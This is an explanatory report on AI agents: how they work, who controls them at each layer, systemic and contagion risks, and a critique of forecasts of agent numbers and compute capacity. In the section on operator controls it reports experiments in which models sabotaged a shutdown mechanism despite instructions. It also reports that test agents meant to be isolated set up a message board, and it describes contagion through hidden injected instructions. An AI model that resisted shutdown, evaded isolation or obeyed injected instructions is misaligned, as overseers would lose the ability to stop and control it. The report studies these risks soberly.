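# How many AI agents there will be, and the risks of concentrating or distributing control over them

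## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to control one?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent asked to book a flight can open the airline's website, compare fares, fill in the form and pay, while a chatbot can only answer questions about flights. Companies now sell agents for research, customer support, software work and office administration, and some market forecasts put the number of agents in the billions within a few years. If there are that many, it matters who can direct or stop them, and whether people are safer when a few organisations hold that power or when many do. Both questions depend on how an agent works, because different parties usually own its parts.

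### How an agent runs

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop". Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote down her definition at a conference where every speaker had used the word "agent" without explaining it.

The model here is a large language model, which only takes in text and produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, gives the example of sending an email. The model only writes a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Engineers often call this program the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) describes it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and resumes it.

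Suppose a shop uses an agent to refund every customer whose parcel is two weeks late. The harness combines the shop's standing instructions, the task and a list of available tools, such as the order database and the payment system, into a text and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to search the database. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which then returns a request to pay a refund. The loop continues until the model returns a final report or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending. The growing text is the agent's short-term memory, as Willison points out. Anything the agent needs next week has to be saved in a file or database so that the harness can add it to a later text.

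People disagree about how independent a program must be to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used products and uses a fairly strict definition. A product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, change things on a computer as well as read them, and adapt to new tasks. Many programs that companies market as agents would not meet these criteria, so any count of agents depends heavily on the definition.

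*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between choosing the goal, which the user does, and choosing the means, which the agent does. The user can itself be software, since some agents set goals for sub-agents. Because the agent chooses the means, someone who gives it a task doesn't know in advance which actions will follow, and needs a way to watch and interrupt the work as well as start it.

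### Why one model can run as many agents at once

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. A company can load the same file onto as many machines as it can afford, and each machine can work on many requests at once. Answering a request doesn't change the file. The details of the shop's refund task are only in the text that the harness sends, so none of them remain in the model afterwards.

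A million agents on one model are therefore a million separate loops, each with its own text, tools and permissions, all calling the same pool of machines. Adding another agent requires more computing time but no new training. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in a single security test in July 2026, according to Perez.

Under this arrangement, the shop can easily stop its own agent by shutting down the harness, but the model keeps serving every other customer. Stopping all the agents is hard for anyone outside the company behind the model. If that company replaces the model file, every agent that calls it behaves differently from the next request onwards, unless the company keeps the old version available.

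### The five layers of control

Controlling an agent means being able to instruct it, update the software it runs on, monitor what it does, or cut it off. Different parties hold these powers, as the table shows. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and environment together, so even a well-trained model can be exploited through a carelessly built harness.

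| Layer | Who holds it | What they can do | What a cut-off at this layer leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The person who gives the agent a task | Set the goal, approve steps, press stop if the product has a stop control | Everyone else's agents |
| Operator | The person or organisation that deploys agents | Write standing instructions, choose tools and models, grant or revoke permissions, read logs | The model, for all its other customers |
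| Provider | The company that trains or serves the model | Replace the model, filter requests, set terms and prices, close accounts | The harness, and any tool calls it has already issued |
| Cloud and chips | Data-centre owners, chip makers, power suppliers | Shut down servers, withhold processors, cut electricity | Copies of the program on other machines |
| Government | Ministries, regulators, courts | Order the other parties to act | Agents beyond its legal reach |

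One person can hold two of these positions. Someone who runs an agent on a home laptop is both its user and its operator. When a customer uses a bank's agent, the customer is only a user and the bank is the operator.

Some products give users limited control over their agents. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented way to do so, even though their agents ran without supervision. On some business platforms, users could only stop all the agents at once.

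Operators have the most detailed control, but some of their controls work much better than others. Instructions are only more text for the model to process, and it may not follow them. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Putting that instruction among the standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority over the user's, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were contrived, and the rate was about 16% in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, so the 97% figure is not a guide to everyday use. The experiment is still a good reason to prefer controls that work whatever the model outputs. For example, the harness is ordinary software, and an operator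 can cut off its access to accounts by revoking its passwords. But an agent that loses one tool may reach the same end through another.

A provider can control the models that many operators use, which no single operator can do. The exception is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't update, monitor or switch off the copies that other people run, and an operator that runs a copy becomes its own provider.

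Cloud servers and chips offer only crude control over agents. A program whose server is shut down can restart elsewhere. Export controls limit who may acquire advanced processors, but not what those processors are used for. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators need. Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found that none in force provided for stopping an agent at the servers, the chips or the power supply.

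Governments mostly act through the other layers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button, but the power to press it belongs to the companies using those systems, not to any public authority.

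One party rarely holds all of this control. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single entity controls the chain from developer to user. OpenAI comes closer than most sellers of agents because it supplies both the model and the harness for its ChatGPT Agent, whereas most sellers rent their model from another company. No one at any layer can recall a message or payment that has already gone out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats reversing an agent's actions as part of stopping it, and assigns that job to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs.

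### Centralised at one layer, distributed at another

Deployment is centralised when few parties hold control at the layer under discussion, and distributed when many independent parties do. Deployment of the same agents can be centralised at one layer and distributed at another.

If 10,000 people each own an agent and all the agents run on one company's model, ownership is distributed but the deployment is completely centralised at the provider layer. Each owner gives separate instructions, so a foolish or malicious owner directs only one agent, but the company can alter or disable all 10,000.

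Something close to this happened in April 2026, when one company's pricing decision changed the terms for thousands of independent agent owners. They were running their agents with a program called OpenClaw, using Anthropic's Claude models on flat-rate subscriptions. On April 4 Anthropic stopped covering such programs under those subscriptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. The following month Anthropic let subscribers use outside agent programs again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

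If one firm runs 10,000 agents, a quarter of them on each of four providers' models, a bad update from one provider affects 2,500 agents. The firm may be able to move their work to the other three providers, depending on its software. Nine of the 30 products in the *AI Agent Index* let customers choose among providers. But the operator layer is centralised, because a mistaken instruction from the firm reaches all 10,000 agents, and so does a thief with the firm's administrator password.

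Both cases can hide further concentration. The four providers might rent machines from the same cloud company, so one outage could stop all four. The 10,000 owners might all have installed the same harness, with the same bug. Calling AI agents "decentralised" is therefore close to meaningless without naming the layer, and some layers today are much more concentrated than others.

### Systemic risk, common failure and contagion

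Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, not just individual parts. Economists developed the idea to explain how the collapse of a few banks could bring down the rest. If a booking agent deleted one hospital's appointments, it would be a serious accident, but the hospital could usually send patients to another one nearby. If booking agents failed in most hospitals on the same morning, the event would be systemic because that option would be gone.

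The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has those capabilities. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object that this could miss a smaller model embedded throughout critical infrastructure, and that research on finance had traced the danger to interactions between institutions. They seem right when the question is about large populations of agents, and the financial sense of the phrase is more useful there.

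A system of agents can break down in two ways. The first is common failure, in which many agents fail at once because they depend on the same thing. If the company serving the 10,000 owners releases an update that misreads dates, every agent starts missing deadlines that day, including agents that have never exchanged a message. The second is contagion, in which a fault or attack spreads from one agent to the next. One owner's agent might read a web page with a hidden malicious instruction, act on it, and send it to other agents, some of which act on it too.

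Contagion and bad updates call for different remedies. Cutting the connections between agents can halt contagion, but it doesn't stop a bad update, which reaches each agent directly from the provider. Using several models limits how many agents a bad update can affect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, models both risks mathematically. In the model, adding more agents never dilutes the risk from a shared foundation model, while contagion stays small as long as each compromised agent passes the problem on to no more than one other, on average. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it supports the distinction between the two risks but doesn't show how large either one is.

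These routes overlap. A weakness that every agent inherits from a shared model also makes it easier for an attack to spread between them, so using a mixture of models helps against contagion too. Nagaraj and Lee describe how agents with nothing in common could still fail together if each defers more to the others when conditions are bad, but no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents do this. Cutting connections can also be difficult. OpenAI meant to keep the 1,200 agents in its July test isolated from one another, but they set up a message board.

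The choice between centralised and distributed deployment depends on how each affects failure, coordination and misuse. The two may differ in how many agents go wrong together and how far the trouble spreads. It also matters whether agents work together better, and more safely, under one controller or under many. Centralised deployment could let a few controllers use large fleets of agents to seize power, while distributed deployment could let a great many people each do serious harm.

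## How many agents are there, and how many do market forecasters expect?

Estimates of the number of AI agents differ enormously, partly because people count different things. Registered agents are all those that someone has set up. Active agents are those that someone used in a given period, usually a day. Concurrent agents are those running at the same moment.

Suppose a million shops each set up a refund agent that runs for ten minutes every Monday. A count of registered agents gives a million all week, while a count of agents active each day gives a million on Monday and zero on Tuesday. If the shops spread their runs evenly over Monday, about 7,000 agents are running at any moment that day.

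More agents can also be running at once than are registered. A bank might register one customer-service agent and run 5,000 copies of it at lunchtime, each handling a different conversation.

The count that matters depends on the risk. An agent that nobody has used for months may still hold the password to a payment system, so a security team needs to know about every registered agent. A bad update does most of its damage through the agents people are relying on that day. Computing power limits how many agents can run at once.

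### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and humans are only supposed to watch. Within days the site claimed to have 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, then discovered that anyone could read its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

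Moltbook had no limit on how fast someone could register accounts, so a short program could create millions of them. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI and not a person with a script. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, had told his agent to register a million users. If those accounts were among the 1.5 million, they made up two thirds of the total.

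The count of 17,000 owners is a better measure of who controls the agents than the count of 1.5 million agents, because each owner could direct all of their own agents. Neither number measures how many agents did anything after registering. The database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, which is very few for a population of 1.5 million, although most activity was in public posts.

### Counts from company registries

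Companies should have better records than Moltbook, since they can restrict who creates an agent. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which keeps an inventory of a customer's agents, including those built with other companies' software. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported that tens of millions of agents had appeared in the registry within two months. Microsoft had found more than 500,000 agents within its own company. Over the previous 28 days, those agents had produced a little over 65,000 responses a day for employees.

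That is about one response per agent every eight days. Even if every response came from a different agent, only about 13% of the agents would have answered an employee on a typical day. Others may have worked in the background, so the share of active agents could be higher, but most of the 500,000 were probably idle.

Microsoft's administrators seem to share this suspicion. They search the registry for unowned, unused and duplicate agents, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). The article also reports that Cowork, the most widely used agent in the company, had 58,000 active users. If Cowork has a single entry in the registry, it adds as much to the total as an agent that one employee built and forgot.

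Some of the 500,000 would not count as agents under a stricter definition, such as that of the *AI Agent Index*, which only includes products that can change things on a computer as well as read them. Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) explains that the company limits its less technical employees to building agents that only look up information, while software engineers can build agents that take actions.

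### Surveys and estimates

Most surveys count companies, so a firm with one agent adds as much to the result as a firm with 500,000. For example, IDC's *Agent Adoption* (December 2025) put the share of enterprises with agents in production at 40% in the United States and 27% in China. IDC is a market research company. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 62% of large enterprises were deploying agents by October 2026 (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*).

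The share is much lower under a stricter definition of adoption. *The five layers AI-first is rewriting* (Gibson, 2026) reported IDC's estimate that 13% of enterprises worldwide run most of their business processes "AI-first" in 2026. Both this figure and the 62% can be true, since a company can have agents answering customers' emails and still do nearly everything else as before, but a headline about "adoption" could use either.

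IDC has also estimated that there were 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and 79.4 million in 2026. TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, a Chinese news item from July 2026, explains that these figures count "daily active agents", a measure proposed earlier that year by Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu. It is meant to count the agents that do useful work in a business each day, which is closer to what most people want to know than the number of registered agents.

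IDC's estimate is hard to compare with Microsoft's registry. If customers' agents were active as rarely as Microsoft's own, only a few million of the tens of millions of registered agents would be active each day. Most of IDC's 79.4 million would then have to be outside the registry, perhaps inside other companies' products, or IDC would have to be using looser criteria to count agents.

A public census could settle some of these questions. *The Invisible Economy* (Chopra, 2025) proposes one that would identify agents, catalogue what they can do and track which human skills they apply. Chopra, a doctoral candidate at MIT, points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring agents. Without public data, he argues, only the companies that build agents will know how agents are changing the economy.

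The idea is sensible, but agents have no equivalent of the addresses that census takers use to find people. An operator can also create or delete thousands of agents between counts. The MIT project's working demonstration avoided the problem by measuring how much work agents could take over in each US state. In North Carolina, for example, it found that automation could put pressure on 116,000 workers. That figure is useful for planning, but it doesn't measure how many agents are at work there.

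### The main forecasts

The most widely quoted forecast is that businesses will have 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft executive, made this prediction in May 2025, according to VKTR's *Microsoft Build 2025*. That November, Microsoft (2025) used the number to promote Agent 365, its software for managing agents. It attributed the number to IDC and disclosed in a footnote that it had sponsored the IDC document.

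Microsoft disclosed its sponsorship at first, and sponsorship doesn't make the forecast wrong. But the company's March 2026 announcement credits the forecast to IDC alone. In June 2026 a Microsoft director presented it at a conference. His slides, *Building Enterprise AI Agents* (Sahibzada, 2026), cite the IDC document by its number but don't mention the sponsor, so the audience could have taken the forecast for independent research. None of these announcements defines an agent or explains how IDC reached the total.

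IDC's own forecast of December 2025 is more informative. Its model tracks agents by type, region and industry, and covers agents inside applications, standalone agents, agents that companies configure without writing code, and agents they build from scratch. IDC expected more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025. The July 2026 version raised the 2025 estimate slightly and extended the forecast to 2030, when IDC expected 2.2 billion agents.

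These later forecasts are much lower than the one Microsoft sponsored. IDC expects the number of active agents to grow by 129.8% a year from 2026 to 2030. At a constant rate, that gives about 420 million in 2028, a third of the 1.3 billion in the Microsoft-sponsored forecast. Different definitions may explain the gap. Microsoft describes the 1.3 billion as agents "in circulation", which could include idle ones, and judging by Microsoft's own experience, it would be unsurprising if two thirds of all agents were idle on a given day.

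Another research company, Gartner (2026), predicts that an average Global Fortune 500 enterprise will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The statement doesn't define an agent or explain how the forecast was made. If "average" means the arithmetic mean, the 500 companies would have about 75 million agents in total. They employ roughly 70 million people, so the forecast comes to about one agent per employee, a ratio Microsoft has already exceeded.

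Gartner's 2025 average of 15 agents per company is harder to believe. Across 500 companies, a mean of 15 would give a total of 7,500 agents, but Microsoft alone had more than 500,000 by the following March. Either Microsoft's agents multiplied very quickly within a few months, or Gartner uses a much stricter definition of an agent, or "average" refers to a typical company, in which case multiplying by 500 doesn't give the total. The 10,000-fold rise in three years is so large partly because the starting number is so low.

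| Forecast | What it counts | Number | Method | Commercial link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, May 2025, as cited by Microsoft | Agents "in circulation" | 1.3 billion by 2028 | No explanation in Microsoft's announcements | Microsoft sponsored it |
| IDC, December 2025 | Actively deployed agents | Over 1 billion by 2029 | Model by type of agent, region and industry | No sponsor named |
| IDC, July 2026, as reported by TMTPost | Daily active agents | 2.2 billion by 2030 | No explanation in the news item | Baidu's founder proposed the measure |
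| Gartner, April 2026 | Agents in use per large company | Over 150,000 by 2028 | No explanation in the statement | No sponsor named |

Executives have been bolder. In September 2024 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, set a goal of one billion agents on the company's Agentforce platform by the end of 2025. IDC estimated that there were 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025, so unless nearly all of Salesforce's agents were idle, he missed his goal by a factor of at least 35. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2024 that he hoped the company would someday have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted the same year that there would eventually be more agents than people.

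Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would feature task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. IDC expected over 40% of enterprise applications to include agentic automation by 2027. Surveys of companies can't show which forecast was right, because a company may use hundreds of applications and report using agents even if only one application has them.

### Testing IDC's 2029 figures

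IDC forecasts that a little over 1 billion agents will carry out 217 billion actions a day in 2029. They would consume 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, at a cost of $68 billion a year. These figures can be checked against one another. The calculations below assume exactly 1 billion agents.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per agent per day | 217 billion ÷ 1 billion | 217 |
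| Tokens or calls per action | 3.7 trillion ÷ 217 billion | About 17 |
| Tokens or calls per agent per day | 3.7 trillion ÷ 1 billion | 3,700 |
| Cost per million tokens or calls | ($68 billion ÷ 365) ÷ 3.7 million | About $50 |

IDC's rate of 217 actions a day is plausible for a busy agent but high for the agents in Microsoft's registry. Even if each of the 65,000 daily responses came from a different agent, every response would have to involve 217 actions to match that rate.

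But 17 tokens per action can't be right for agents that run on language models. Seventeen tokens make about a dozen words, and a request to send one short email is longer than that. Before writing the request, the model also reads its instructions, the list of tools and the history of the task, which can easily total thousands of tokens.

The total is too small as well. Google reportedly processed more than 30 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, about eight times what IDC expects all the world's agents to use in 2029. Google's number covers everything its models do, including answering ordinary searches, so the comparison isn't exact.

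OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, is a closer match. It was handling 130.9 trillion tokens a week by November 2026, 80% of them from agents, according to Eclibra's *Агенты стали главным потребителем ИИ* (2026). That is about 15 trillion agent tokens a day through a single service, four times IDC's forecast for the whole world three years later. Eclibra is a weak source, a Russian site whose author profile describes an AI agent. Still, most agents don't go through OpenRouter, so Eclibra's numbers would have to be far too high for IDC's forecast to be right.

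The problem most likely lies in the unit. *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of IDC slides from April 2026 (Perilli, 2026), labels the 3.7 trillion "Tokens/day" in one place and uses "tokens/calls" in others. A call is one request to a model or another program, and a single call to a model may contain thousands of tokens, so the two can't meaningfully be added together.

The numbers are more plausible if IDC meant calls rather than tokens. Seventeen calls per action would be reasonable if an "action" is a small job, such as checking and paying one refund. At 1,000 tokens per call, the world's agents would use 3.7 quadrillion tokens a day, over a hundred times as many as Google used in 2025. The cost would be about five cents per million tokens, which is very low but perhaps not impossible for small models by 2029. If IDC meant tokens, the cost would be $50 per million, and the price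 of most commercial models was already well below that in 2025.

It's also possible that IDC counts many programs that hardly use a language model. For example, a program could file invoices by fixed rules, use a model only for the occasional illegible one, and so perform hundreds of actions a day on very few tokens. A billion such programs would be much less dramatic than a billion agents that decide for themselves how to do a task.

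A later IDC forecast has a similar problem. In September 2026, IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur published a report that repeats the July estimates of agent numbers and adds a forecast of token use. TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施，2026年中国智能算力规模预计增长87.9%* reported that world token consumption would grow by 4,822.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. That is about a 49-fold increase each year and nearly a 6-million-fold increase over the four years, while the number of agents rises only 28-fold.

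If OpenRouter's 15 trillion agent tokens a day grew that much, each of the 2.2 billion agents in 2030 would use about 460,000 tokens every second. Working backwards from IDC's forecast of 3.7 trillion tokens a day in 2029 gives a figure for 2026 that is also implausible: 31 million tokens a day for the whole world, or less than half a token per agent.

The report's figures for China are also inconsistent with each other. Token use there would grow by 3,499.3% a year, or about 1.7 million-fold over four years, while China's AI computing capacity would grow about fourfold. Each token would then need roughly 400,000 times less computing than today. Someone may have labelled the four-year growth as annual growth. In that case, the world's token use would rise 49-fold by 2030, and each agent would use slightly less than twice as many tokens, which is plausible.

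This makes IDC's token figures unsuitable for estimating how much computing power a billion agents would need. It doesn't refute IDC's count of agents, which may rest on separate evidence about how many companies and people will use them.

### Why forecasts of adoption mislead

IDC's agent numbers are very sensitive to the growth rate. Its estimates for 2025 and 2026 imply that the number of active agents grew 2.8-fold in a year. If that pace continued, there would be 4.7 billion in 2030, more than double IDC's forecast. If the multiplier fell to 1.8, there would be about 830 million. A year or two of rough estimates isn't enough to know which of these to expect, and any error in the starting number carries through to the 2030 figure.

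The definition of an agent can also change during the forecast period. Software companies have good reason to call their products agents while agents are in fashion. If a company relabels the search assistant in its office software as an agent, it may add thousands of agents to the total even though the software does nothing new. Merging many small agents into one general-purpose agent like Cowork would reduce the count, even if employees delegated more work to it.

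IDC's surveys separate companies that are evaluating or piloting agents from those that use them in production, but a statement that a company is "deploying" agents can cover either. IDC also predicted that half of AI applications and services in Asia and the Pacific would fail to get past proof of concept by 2027. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, as Blake notes. Agents can stay in the registry after a trial ends, so cancelled projects may even raise the count of registered agents.

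Financial interests are another reason for caution. Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, and Inspur sells the servers on which models run. Both gain if customers believe agents are about to multiply. Gartner published its figure of 150,000 agents per company in an announcement of six steps for managing "agent sprawl", a subject on which it sells advice. This doesn't show that anyone inflated a number, but low forecasts are less likely to reach the public because they make poor advertisements.

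Revenue forecasts are more modest. According to Blake, Deloitte expects the "autonomous enterprise" market to grow from $8.5 billion in 2026 to between $35 billion and $45 billion in 2030. The market would be four or five times as large, while IDC expects the number of active agents to grow 28-fold over the same years. Even the top of Deloitte's range for 2030 is below the $68 billion that IDC expects agents' tokens to cost in 2029. The two forecasts describe rather different futures, though the companies may define the market differently.

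The forecasts are still useful. They agree that the number of agents will grow, and the registries show that large organisations already have more agents than anyone can review by hand. If the number of active agents slightly less than doubled each year from IDC's estimate for 2026, it would reach a billion in 2030, so a billion around then is plausible even if IDC is too optimistic about growth. Registered agents could pass a billion sooner, because setting one up costs almost nothing.

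Forecasts can also underestimate how much agents do. Traffic through OpenRouter suggests that agents were already doing far more in 2026 than IDC's token figures allowed for in 2029. An agent that checks a calendar once a day and one that writes software around the clock both count as one active agent, although the second may use many thousands of times more computing power.

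## How many agents could the world's computing power run?

The number of agents that can run at the same moment depends on the world's supply of AI chips. The calculation is a single division:

concurrent agents = computing capacity ÷ computing needed per agent

A company with 1,000 chips, each able to keep 50 agents working, can run 50,000 agents at once.

Both the world's computing power and the amount each agent needs are hard to estimate. Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, and an agent's needs depend on the size of its model, the amount of text it must process at once and the speed its users expect. Researchers have tried several ways around these problems, but their estimates for the same hardware can differ by a factor of 70 or more.

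### Counting in human brains

Researchers using the older approach assume that an AI as capable as a person would need about as much computing as a human brain does, and divide the available computing by that amount.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, tried to work out how many AI workers OpenAI's hardware could run. It estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day, or roughly 10²⁰ a second. Dividing that by 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

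Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs per second, and the number of workers the chips could run is inversely proportional to that figure. If it were 10¹³, the same chips could run about ten million workers. Today's models also need far fewer operations than a brain is assumed to. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. At 30 tokens a second, that is less than 2% of the 10¹⁵ assumed for a brain.

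People first did such calculations to estimate how large the first population of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be once it was built. AGI means AI that can do almost any mental work a human professional can. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy, so the same chips can run many copies afterwards.

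His colleague Tom Davidson applied the same reasoning to a real model. He estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could produce about 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second, which he took as human speed, they could run 300,000 copies. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrived. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described millions of copies running by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of one model at about 30 times human speed.

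These estimates are closer than they look, because some count copies and others count human-equivalents. *AI 2027*'s 200,000 fast copies would do as much thinking as 6 million people. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much computing power better models would need. Davidson assumed that a larger model would need more per token, while Aschenbrenner expected gains in efficiency to cancel the increase. Each estimate covers only the chips of a single project, so none is an estimate for the world.

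### Counting in tokens

Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, since companies' hardware and traffic offer some evidence about those. It estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of OpenAI's daily token volume into a median of 19 trillion. The first was based on OpenAI's hardware, which had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI used around 44% of that power to run models rather than to train them or do experiments, which was enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day, given the estimated computing power GPT-5 needed per token. The second estimate, based on usage, was 20 trillion. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, at an average of 4,000 tokens each, and OpenAI's business customers added perhaps a quarter to that.

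It then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work, and again it used two methods:

| Conversion | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take a person an hour | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The first row treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought. That can be badly wrong in either direction. GPT-5 can translate a page in far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would fill, but it may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on an hour's debugging. The second row relies on performance measured in tests by the evaluation group METR, but only for software.

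Combining the two conversions gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative, and the interval is so wide that the estimate gives only a rough idea of scale. The median is 70 times the brain-based figure for the same chips, although Epoch AI gives the gap as 500 times.

These agents count as workers only on tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do, however much computing power it used.

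A digital worker is also different from a concurrent agent. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough for 7 million agents writing 30 tokens a second each. This matches the number of digital workers only by coincidence. An agent that never stops writes 2.6 million tokens a day. That is the work of about 11 people if estimated from the speed of human thought, but somewhere between a third of a person and three people if estimated from the software tests.

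The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the world's total AI computing power, which in January 2026 was about 14 times OpenAI's. If everyone else used their chips as OpenAI did, the world had enough for roughly 95 million digital workers.

### Measuring agents on real chips

A more direct method has existed since June 2026, when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, introduced a test of how many coding agents a chip can serve at an acceptable speed (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026).

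It recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. The test replays many of these sessions at once on the same machine, pausing briefly where the original agent waited for a tool. It doubles the number of agents until the machine responds too slowly, then searches for the highest number that still meets the target. To meet it, at least three quarters of requests must produce text at the required speed, and 95% must start producing it within a set time.

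The chip maker NVIDIA reported the results for its GB300, one of its newest chips at the time, and the older H200. Both ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, with a target of 30 tokens a second per agent.

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Concurrent agents per megawatt of chip power | 61,400 | 2,600 |

NVIDIA had an interest in the result of the comparison and tuned the GB300 system itself. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautioned that systems it sets up may have more room for improvement, so part of the 41-fold gap per chip may come from tuning. Artificial Analysis and another NVIDIA post give the slowest target speed as 20 tokens a second, not 30.

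The power figures cover only the processor and its memory, not cooling, networking or the ordinary processors that run the agents' tools. If these doubled the power needed per chip, a megawatt would support about 31,000 agents on GB300s.

NVIDIA had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. At the measured 57.5 agents per chip, they could run about 86 million agents at once if every chip did nothing else.

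A separate estimate supports that order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all 3.4 million of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, running another large Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains. Epoch AI calculated how long each step would take in theory, then corrected the result against 111 real test runs. The last two columns below divide these totals by 30 tokens a second per agent.

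| Text read per request | Tokens written per second, all chips | Concurrent agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 670 million | 196 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 200 million | 59 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 17 million | 5 |

The sessions in AA-AgentPerf average about 27,000 tokens per request, so the middle row is the fair comparison. Its 59 agents per chip is close to NVIDIA's 57.5, but the match is partly luck. Kimi K2.6 is a smaller model and Epoch AI's mix of chips includes the older GB200, and these differences offset each other. In both calculations, a new chip can run dozens of agents on a model of this kind.

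### Why long texts and large models need so much more

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing power could run only one fortieth as many agents if each request involved 16 times as much text. This is in large part because longer requests need more memory.

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token it writes. To write a token, the chip has to fetch both the model's parameters and the agent's cache from memory. It can fetch the parameters once for a whole batch of agents, but it has to fetch a separate cache for each one.

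For Kimi K2.6, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the cache for an 8,000-token text takes up about 280 megabytes, so the caches of roughly 1,800 agents contain as much data as the parameters. At 128,000 tokens, each cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and 110 agents are enough to reach the same total. Beyond that point, each additional agent noticeably increases the work of writing every token. Reading a long text in the first place also takes a lot of computation, because part of that work grows with the square of the text's length.

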